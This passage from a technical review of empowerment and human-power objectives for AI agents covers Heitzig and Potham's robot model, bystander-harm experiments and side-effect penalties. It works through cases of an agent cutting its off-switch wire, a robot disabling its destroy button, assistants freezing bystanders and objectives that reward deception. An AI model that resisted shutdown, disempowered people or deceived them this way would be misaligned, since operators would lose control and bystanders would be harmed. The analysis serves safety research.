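The companion also needed a model of what the player would do. At first, the companion treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it, so it tended to stay out of the player's range. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a trust rule that ignores any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. In another scene, where enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first and then killed the player's attacker if the player could survive a hit, but sacrificed itself if the player had one health point left.

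In a later study, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) created an opponent by reversing the sign on the player's empowerment. The opponent looked three steps ahead and used the same rule about injuries. On a platform surrounded by lava that removed one health point per step, the opponent pushed the player off and blocked the way back.

When the opponent could also heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed the player just enough to prevent death and never enough for the player to get back to the platform. A living player added to the opponent's own empowerment because it gave the opponent something to control. When the researchers lowered the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, the opponent let the player die.

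Healing therefore isn't evidence that a character is protecting someone's power, because it can also keep a victim alive and under control. Both studies describe individual scenes and do not report survival rates over many games, so they show what behavior these objectives can produce but not how often.

### Estimating empowerment from skills

The opponent study calculated its scores exhaustively, which is impossible in larger games. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates empowerment from the skills an agent can carry out from a given state. A skill is a labelled policy, and the agent learns skills that lead to recognisably different results.

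A neural network classifier predicts which skill was used from the starting state and a later state. With eight equally likely skills, the estimate is log₂(1 ÷ ⅛), or 3 bits, if the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1. The estimate is 2 bits at a probability of ½ and 0 at ⅛, which is no better than guessing. On average, the estimate can't exceed the mutual information between the skill and the later state, so it gives a lower bound on empowerment. Because the skills are policies, they can also react to events such as the bridge tilting.

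The method trains two policies together. One carries out skills, and the other moves the agent to states where the estimate is high. In each training episode, the second policy acts first, and the agent then carries out a random skill from the state it reached. When the researchers trained the two policies separately, the agent no longer reliably reached useful states.

The largest test used a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The game has 17 actions, and each observation is 1,345 numbers. The agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode without any reward for them. The best earlier result for an agent without task rewards was about 5.5.

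Ji and colleagues say both results used one billion training steps, but their table of settings lists two billion. The table also lists extra simulated steps for the classifier, which are not included in the total. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

Early in training, the agent also built shelters from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. The researchers show selected examples of construction from all five training runs. They also show the agent dodging and killing zombies and skeletons, and explain this behavior by arguing that a dead agent has no empowerment. But they report no survival rate, so we can't tell from the examples whether the agent lived longer than one trained in another way.

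The classifier's only input was the agent's inventory. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent rewarded for controlling them might learn a skill that lowers its health. This removes one incentive for self-harm, but the classifier can't distinguish a healthy agent from a dying one with the same inventory.

The other tests show that a higher estimate doesn't always mean better behaviour. One used a simulated four-legged robot that could walk around an arena and kick a ball. With a more flexible classifier, the estimate for walking rose, but the robot covered less ground and ended up further from the centre. In the version that measured control over the ball, the robot barely moved it. The classifier had learned to tell apart skills that differed only slightly and achieved almost nothing.

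In Crafter, the agents with the most achievements, more than nine, were trained with a version of the reward that no longer gave a lower bound on empowerment. The proof that training improves the bound also assumes a perfect classifier, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't exist in practice. An estimate from imperfect networks can therefore exceed the true value.

### Scoring language-model agents

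In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) score an agent by the mutual information between its action and a later state under its own policy. The score therefore measures what the agent does instead of the most it could do. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero, even if it could take many others.

The EELMA method first converts text observations and actions into lists of numbers. It then trains networks to estimate the probability of a later state, both with and without information about the action, and averages the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

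In small text games, the estimates closely matched direct calculation. The method also worked with different wordings of the same situation. With reworded descriptions of a grid, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that counted each wording as a separate state. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

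The researchers then scored three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, in WebArena, a set of simulated websites with realistic tasks. The correlation between the score and task reward, discounted for the number of steps, was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. The score had no clear relationship with reward on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Because the study covered only three models, even the high correlations are weak evidence that the score predicts ability in general.

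In another test, the agent had to find a username and password to use a shop's administration page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127. The true value for an action can't be negative when averaged over its possible results, so the negative score must come from limited samples or errors in the networks.

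Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to detect agents that gain more access than intended. But the definition has no term for failure, so a lockout would appear only as a low score afterwards. An agent that keeps repeating a useless action would also score low, and someone monitoring the scores couldn't tell the two apart.

The action that causes the lockout can score very high. Suppose an agent deletes its own account one time in ten, and otherwise takes harmless actions that all lead to the same page. Deletion makes the locked-out state certain instead of 10 percent likely, so it scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, while the harmless actions score 0.15. The high score correctly marks deletion as decisive, but it would be wrong to interpret it as a gain in power, because deletion reduces the agent's power.

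### Learning which states are survivable

Most designers don't have a complete model to use for the deletion procedure. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) run the procedure on a fixed set of records, so the agent doesn't have to try dangerous actions during training. In each round, a recorded step counts as a success if it broke no safety rule and led to a state that survived the previous round. A network estimates the probability of success from each state, and the method deletes states with a probability below 10 percent.

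Mistakenly deleting a state is worse than mistakenly keeping one, because a deleted state can't return and its loss may cause further deletions. The method therefore protects a state from deletion if it was followed by enough safe steps in the recorded data. Without this protection, the resulting agents broke more safety rules and earned less reward.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. They compared the learned kernel with a separate calculation on a fine grid. The method classified 0.42 percent of doomed states as safe and 0.62 percent of safe states as doomed. An earlier method, FISOR, classified no doomed states as safe, but it classified 5.5 percent of safe states as doomed. The new method was more accurate overall, but a designer who cares mainly about avoiding crashes might prefer FISOR.

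On all 17 robot and driving tasks, the new method kept the average cost of collisions, speeding and other violations to at most 11 percent of the limit. This cost combines different kinds of violation, so it isn't a death rate. At each step, the agent takes its preferred action if that action's estimated safety is at least 0.99. Otherwise it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of ten, even if none is safe.

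The proof that the method recovers the kernel assumes that actions have deterministic results and that safe actions are common enough in the records. Suppose the records come from an agent acting at random in Room A. It takes the safe action 12.5 percent of the time, which is often enough for the method to keep the room in the kernel. With three more lethal actions, the agent would take the safe action only 9.1 percent of the time. The method would then delete the room once the records contained no long enough run of safe steps, even though an agent could live there forever. The estimate therefore depends on what the recorded agent usually did as well as on what an agent could do.

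*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* covers agents that continue to collect data. It trains a safety filter entirely in a learned model of the environment. The filter replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one it classifies as viable. It receives a reward for each step that stays safe and within the region where the model is reliable, and a large penalty otherwise. A smaller penalty discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary.

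On a task where a cart had to reach a target while balancing a pole, the method had at most one failure in each of its ten training runs. On this task and on a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. These counts exclude failures during the initial data collection. One of those three methods, which had no safety mechanism, did better at both tasks.

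### Records with few or no deaths

Records of past behaviour tend to contain too few deaths, because careful operators avoid danger and a destroyed robot may not save its last moments. Suppose 1,000 agents enter Room B, and a falling rock kills each with probability 0.1 per step. About 590 survive five steps. If a designer keeps only the survivors' records, they will estimate the hazard as zero and five-step empowerment as 1.58 bits instead of 0.94. Even a full set of records may contain no deaths if the danger is rare.

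If the records include no deaths, a classifier also has no examples of lethal actions. If a careful operator in Room A always takes the safe action, 10,000 records give no more information about the other seven actions than one record does. A designer who assumes untried actions are safe will count eight viable actions. Assuming they are lethal gives the correct count of one in Room A, but if the operator in Room B also repeated a single action, it gives one there too, when the correct count is three.

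Designers can reduce this problem by training more on failures. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, some simulated runs start from states in earlier failed runs, and others from states in runs that earned high rewards. When the researchers removed both kinds of simulated run, failures increased on the cart task. They attribute the increase mainly to the loss of the runs that started from failed ones, but they didn't test the two kinds separately.

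Adding extra failures to the training data helps a filter learn where danger begins, but it makes failure look more common than it is. If 1 percent of runs end in death and the designer includes each fatal run ten times, deaths make up 9.2 percent of the data. To correct the hazard estimate, the designer has to give each copy a tenth of the weight of a nonfatal run. Records should also distinguish runs that ended in failure from those that reached a time limit, as Wang and Zhang do, because otherwise an agent that survived to the limit may be counted as dead.

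### Signs that an estimate is wrong

- The score is outside its possible range. Empowerment can't be negative, and one-step empowerment with 17 actions can't exceed log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits.
- A dead agent scores above zero, or so does a living one whose controls the designer has disconnected.
- The estimate rises during training while survival time, distance covered or another direct measure of behaviour gets worse.
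- Adding a lethal action to the simulator raises the score, or splitting one kind of death into two does.
- Looking a few steps further ahead reverses the ranking of two states.
- Rewording the observations, or retraining with a different random seed, changes the score by more than the difference between the agents in the comparison.
- Agents often die in states that the estimated kernel includes, or survive for a long time in states that it excludes.

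## Giving an AI system a measure of power as its objective

A designer can use a measure of power to score the AI system's own power, so that people can monitor or limit it. A designer can also use it to score the power of the people around the system, and have the system preserve that power. The six requirements suit either use, but a measure that meets them is dangerous if an AI system maximises its own score.

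### Why an agent that maximises its own options resists shutdown

Shutdown ends an agent's choices just as destruction does. Suppose an agent in Room B maximises its survival-weighted choice with γ = 0.9, and its operators press an off switch with probability 0.1 at each step. Its score is 1.58/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 8.3 bits. The agent could instead use one step to cut the wire to the switch. It would have no other choice during that step, and the operators could still press the switch first with probability 0.1. The agent would cut the wire because doing so raises its score to 0.81 × 15.8, or 12.8 bits.

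Unlike the theorems about POWER, this argument doesn't depend on how many shutdown states the model has, because the agent pursues its own options directly. A measure of power should give destruction the lowest possible score, but an agent with that measure as its objective would treat shutdown as the worst possible outcome.

Reversing the sign of the objective doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that minimises its own power does best by destroying itself, like the agent whose rewards are all negative. A cap on the score works better. If the designer ignores everything above 8 bits, the agent in Room B gains nothing by cutting the wire. But an agent whose score is below the cap still has a reason to cut the wire.

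A score of a system's own power is also useful for monitoring systems with other objectives. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and tells a person its findings, some of which only the robot can understand and use. The robot may then gain more power than the person without aiming to. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the person's power grows too.

### Long-term human power

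Heitzig and Potham's own objective contains no term for the robot's power. It starts from individual power, I, and combines it over people, time and uncertainty:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)},\qquad L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

P measures everyone's power at one moment, and L measures long-term human power. Both are based on sums of penalties. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits of power adds a penalty of 1, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with unlimited power adds nothing. P is minus the logarithm of the total. Each moment then has a penalty of 2^(−ηP), and L adds up these penalties over the future, discounted by the robot's factor γ_r.

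The three exponents set three kinds of aversion:

- ξ governs inequality between people. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0. At ξ = 1, this protects a person against one other. Protection against a million others takes a ξ of about 20.
- η governs inequality over time. At η = 1 and without discounting, 1 bit at each of two moments costs 1 in total, while 2 bits at one moment and none at the other cost 1.25.
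- ρ governs uncertainty. At ρ = 1, a coin flip between total costs of 1 and 8 beats a certain cost of 5. At ρ = 2, the certain cost wins.

The axioms don't require all of these aversions. They allow three families of formula for combining power over time: a plain discounted sum of P, one that favours peaks of power, and one that penalises low points. Heitzig and Potham chose the last because they want the robot to keep power steady over time.

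Each person added to the sum lowers P, so P depends on who is counted. Two people with 1 bit each give P = 0, and one such person alone gives P = 1. If the model dropped the dead from the sum, a robot could therefore raise P by killing one of the two. If the dead person stays in the sum at 0 bits, the killing lowers P to −0.58. Adding a third person with 1 bit to the original two also lowers P to −0.58, so by this measure a birth is as bad as a death. Heitzig and Potham expect such questions of population ethics to arise and leave them open.

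The robot softly maximises L, which means that it usually picks the best action but gives every action some probability:

$$\pi_r(a)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(a)},\qquad Q_r(a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\,2^{-L(s')}$$

The robot is 2^β_r times as likely to choose an action that scores 1 bit higher. If it always took the top-scoring action, it would exploit any error in its model and any aspect of power that the formula misses. But with a low β_r, it would often take actions that it correctly expects to disempower people.

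### When everything ends early

Every moment lowers the total in this formula, so ending the future early can leave the total higher. Heitzig and Potham don't work out such a case. The figures below are new calculations from their formula for one person who has 1 bit of power while alive and 0 when dead, with all three exponents set to 1 and γ_r = 0.9.

| Future | Total cost | Long-term power L |
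|---|---|---|
| Death at once, and the model ends | 1 | 0 |
| Ten living steps, then death, and the model ends | 3.61 | −1.85 |
| Death at once, with the dead state repeated to the same length | 6.86 | −2.78 |

If the model ends when the person dies, the robot prefers their immediate death to ten steps of life. If the dead state instead repeats until both futures are equally long, the robot prefers that the person live. If it doesn't repeat, the robot prefers this only when the person has more than log₂(1/(1 − γ_r)) bits of power, however long they would live. For γ_r = 0.9, this is equivalent to being able to attain more than ten goals with certainty, and for γ_r = 0.99, more than 100.

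Heitzig and Potham generally use a finite game with terminal states, after which nothing counts. One of their axioms requires that adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the score unchanged, so a missing step counts the same as a step of unlimited power. But when they analyse a robot's destruction in their appendix, the destroyed state leads back to itself forever. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Heitzig co-wrote, also repeats an absorbing state to fill out its time window, though only for its own measures.

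The fault appears only when a death ends the model. If other people live on, the dead person stays in the sum and keeps adding a penalty at each step. The outcome most exposed to the fault is therefore everyone's death, and a designer should repeat the final state at least in that case.

A second problem, which repetition doesn't solve, is that a dead person can still have a positive score. A dead person whose surroundings happen to satisfy four goals scores 2 bits, and if that state repeats forever, L is −1.32. For a living person who has 1 bit forever, L is lower, at −2.32. In identical surroundings, a living person also gets credit for the goals that already hold, but a robot may be choosing between different surroundings, so it could prefer a tidy world with a dead person to an untidy one with a living person.

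Counting only goals that the person attains while alive removes that credit, but the designer must then set a minimum score for a dead person. In the example above, any minimum below −2.32 bits makes life score higher than death, even if the model ends at death.

The soft policy also leaves some risk that the robot will kill someone. Suppose the robot has to choose once among eight actions. One leaves the person with 1 bit of power forever, and the other seven kill them, with the dead state repeated at 0 bits. The long-term scores are −2.32 and −3.32, a difference of 1 bit. At β_r = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, the robot picks a lethal action 18 percent of the time. At β_r = 20, it does so about seven times in a million. The danger is greatest for people who already have little power, because the formula gives closer scores to their life and their death.

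### Menus, confirmations and dangerous tools

Heitzig and Potham work out what the robot would do in several small situations. If it chooses how many options to offer one person, each leading to a different terminal state, it usually picks the number that gives them the most power. It would offer 18 options at ζ = 1.5 to the person whose best menu had nine at ζ = 2. In their 2025 paper, they let β, which measures how reliably people pick what they want, vary between situations. This gives the robot a reason to favour situations where people choose well.

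The next case concerns mistaken orders. A person wants the robot to do A or B, and gives the wrong order with probability ε each time. The robot commits itself to act only after the person has given the same order k times in a row. If the answers differ, they start again. The person's capability for either goal is

$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

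where γ_h is the person's discount factor. With γ_h = 0.99 and ε = 0.1:

| Times the person gives the order | Chance of the wrong action | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. In the 2025 version it asks twice, because that version doesn't discount the first round. If the person is impatient (γ_h = 0.9), the robot obeys immediately. It never refuses outright, because the person could attain neither goal if it did.

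The result assumes that the robot cares only about the person's power at that moment (γ_r = 0). Such a robot asks for as many confirmations before serving tea as before doing something fatal. According to the 2025 paper, a robot that cares about later power would ask more often, since the person keeps the choice for longer.

Heitzig and Potham also discuss a robot that can give someone the means to harm themselves. They claim, without a formal analysis, that the robot would hand over the means only if it believed the person would most probably not use them for self-harm. They say its aversion to inequality would make it even more reluctant to hand over the means to harm others.

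The formula supports a weaker claim, that the robot will withhold a tool if it is dangerous enough. Suppose a tool raises a person's power from 1 bit to 2, but at each step they have probability q of killing themselves with it. With γ_r = 0.9, exponents of 1 and a dead state that repeats forever, the robot hands over the tool if q is below 5.6 percent. Near that limit, the person has about a 44 percent chance of dying within ten steps. If the model ended at death instead, the robot would hand over the tool at any q, and its score would rise with q.

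### Allowing a pause but preventing destruction

In the last example, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. One person has y bits of power while the robot is active and helping, and only x bits otherwise. Each working button adds 1 bit, because choosing whether to pause the robot, or whether to destroy it, counts as a choice among goals. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q.

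Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most parameter values the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, unless p, q or the value of its help is too large. The person loses the robot's help only temporarily if it is paused, but permanently if it is destroyed. In an example with y = 100, x = 90 and γ_r = 0.99, the robot allows pauses if p is below about 1/11.

That threshold is doubtful. The proof gives y bits a cost of y^(−ξη), but their own definition of L gives 2^(−ξηy). With the second cost and exponents of 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to no buttons if p is below 1/(γ_r(2^d − 1)), where d = y − x is the value of its help in bits:

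| Value of the robot's help, d | Highest chance of a pause per step that it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | any |
| 2 bits | 34% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

The general pattern still holds, but a very helpful robot tolerates far fewer pauses. At 10 bits, the limit is about one pause in 1,000 steps, instead of the published figure of one in 11.

The same recalculation shows that even a robot that gives the person no help (d = 0) disables the destroy button if the person would press it more than about 0.5 percent of the time, because destruction would still take away the person's choice of whether to pause it. This result depends on the model repeating the destroyed state forever. If the model instead ended at destruction, this robot would score higher on its objective when the person pressed the button.

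This robot protects itself for the person's sake and not, like the agent that cut the wire in Room B, for its own, but the operators have a disabled switch in both cases. They may have good reasons for pressing it that the robot's model leaves out, such as a fault in the robot.

Heitzig and Potham suggest building in the assumption that, at each step, the robot has a small probability of breaking down, or of becoming corrupted and starting to minimise human power. This should discourage the robot from making people dependent on it. People who depend on it less would also lose less if it were paused, so it would have less reason to prevent a pause.

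### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person may take power from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere once they reached it. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander's power.

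The researchers measured the mutual information between a person's next three actions and the resulting state, under the policies that everyone actually followed. An assistant disempowered the bystander if this score, added up over an episode, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 five-by-five layouts for each of four kinds of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, maximising empowerment | Bystander disempowered, inferring the goal |
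|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another never moved the box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

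More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the objective made a significant difference only for the two kinds of assistant that could move any box. But the rates are hard to interpret because the definition counts any drop in the bystander's score, however small. If the researchers applied it literally to noisy estimates, an assistant with no systematic effect would show a drop in about half the layouts, which is close to several of the rates in the table. The 96 percent rate is much harder to attribute to noise.

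Yang and colleagues also prove a general condition for harm. The assistant disempowers the bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough that the bystander loses more than it gains elsewhere.

One attempted remedy was an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It was tested on 110 layouts, in 106 of which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In 52 percent of those 106, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect. The user earned significantly less reward under the new objective.

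An AI system that maximizes the sum of people's power may still greatly reduce one person's power to increase another's. If the user goes from 3 bits to 5 while the bystander goes from 1 to 0, the sum rises from 4 to 5, but Heitzig and Potham's P, with ξ = 1, falls from 0.68 to −0.04. Their formula would protect the bystander if the designer includes that person among the people it covers.

### Constraints on lost options

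Instead of maximising anyone's power, a designer can give an AI system an ordinary task and penalise it for changing what is possible. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty in *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019). It compares the current state s with a baseline s′, the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing:

$$d(s,s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s',x)-R(s,x),\,0\big)$$

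R(s,x) measures how easily the system can get from state s to state x. In a deterministic world, R(s,x) is γ raised to the number of steps on the shortest route, or 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, and gains don't offset losses.

This penalty is large for dying, because death makes every other state unreachable, but it also counts deaths among the states that the system can lose. In Room A, with seven kinds of death, γ = 0.9 and doing nothing as the safe action, dying makes the room and the six other deaths unreachable, for a penalty of (1 + 6 × 0.9)/8, or 0.80. Fencing off all seven deaths makes the room safe, but the penalty is almost as large, at 7 × 0.9/8, or 0.79. If the average covers only viable states, the penalty is 1 for dying and 0 for building the fence.

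Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed another penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which the system isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, the system estimates how well it could achieve each goal after taking that action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these two estimates across the goals, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

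Because this penalty uses absolute differences, it counts gains in attainable value as well as losses, so it also discourages the system from gaining power. Suppose operators are about to shut a system down, and an auxiliary goal is worth 10 if the system keeps running and 0 if it doesn't. Blocking the shutdown raises the attainable value from 0 to 10, so the penalty is 10. Relative reachability does not penalise this, since the system only gains reachable states. Neither method penalises the system for letting the shutdown happen, because that is the baseline.

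Both methods measure what the system could do, so they protect people only indirectly. If a person's death makes no difference to how well the system could achieve its auxiliary goals, attainable utility preservation does not penalise it. Relative reachability does penalise an irreversible death, but treats it as one loss of reachable states among many. Yang and colleagues add that a state can remain reachable after a bystander has lost control over it, because someone else can still bring it about. An assistant could take over all of a person's decisions without reducing reachability.

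Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could also use long-term human power as a constraint while the system helps a particular person. One version permits an action only if the expected future is at least as good as keeping everyone's present power constant forever. For a person with 1 bit of power at γ_r = 0.9, the total penalty can be at most 5. If the model ends when the person dies, immediate death adds a penalty of only 1, so the constraint permits killing them. If the dead state repeats instead, the penalty is 10 and the constraint forbids it.

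### The case for and against such objectives

Human power is attractive as an objective mainly because the system doesn't need to know what people want. Goals are hard to infer and they change, and a system that is sure of someone's goal may close off every other option. The objective also leads the system to ask for confirmation, make binding commitments and usually accept a pause, so the designer needn't add a separate rule for each. Commitments help because people can plan better if they know how the system will respond. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a fully optimising system serves one perfectly rational person, it does at least as well by committing to its best policy as by keeping its options open.

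The experimental support is slight. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside without knowing the person's goal. The experiment had only one person and one layout, and none of the outcomes described was fatal.

The most serious objection is that the score depends on a model of how people behave. The tool that adds 1 bit and may kill its user is an example. If the robot puts the risk at 1 percent per step, it calculates that long-term power will rise from −2.32 to −1.64 and hands over the tool. If the real risk is 10 percent, long-term power falls to −2.60, but the robot has no evidence against its decision until someone dies.

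Training could make such errors systematic. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might end up with a convenient but inaccurate world model in which people have more power than they do. *Goal Revelation* likewise finds that its guarantees hold for real people only as far as the model of them is accurate. It also warns that a system maximising people's ability to attain goals can game the choice of goals, and that rewarding a system for its own measurement corrupts the measurement. It therefore recommends using one of its bounds to monitor systems but not to train them.

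Even with an accurate model, the objective can favour deception. If people would coordinate better with false beliefs about one another, the robot may have reason to encourage those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts, which would discourage this deception. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.
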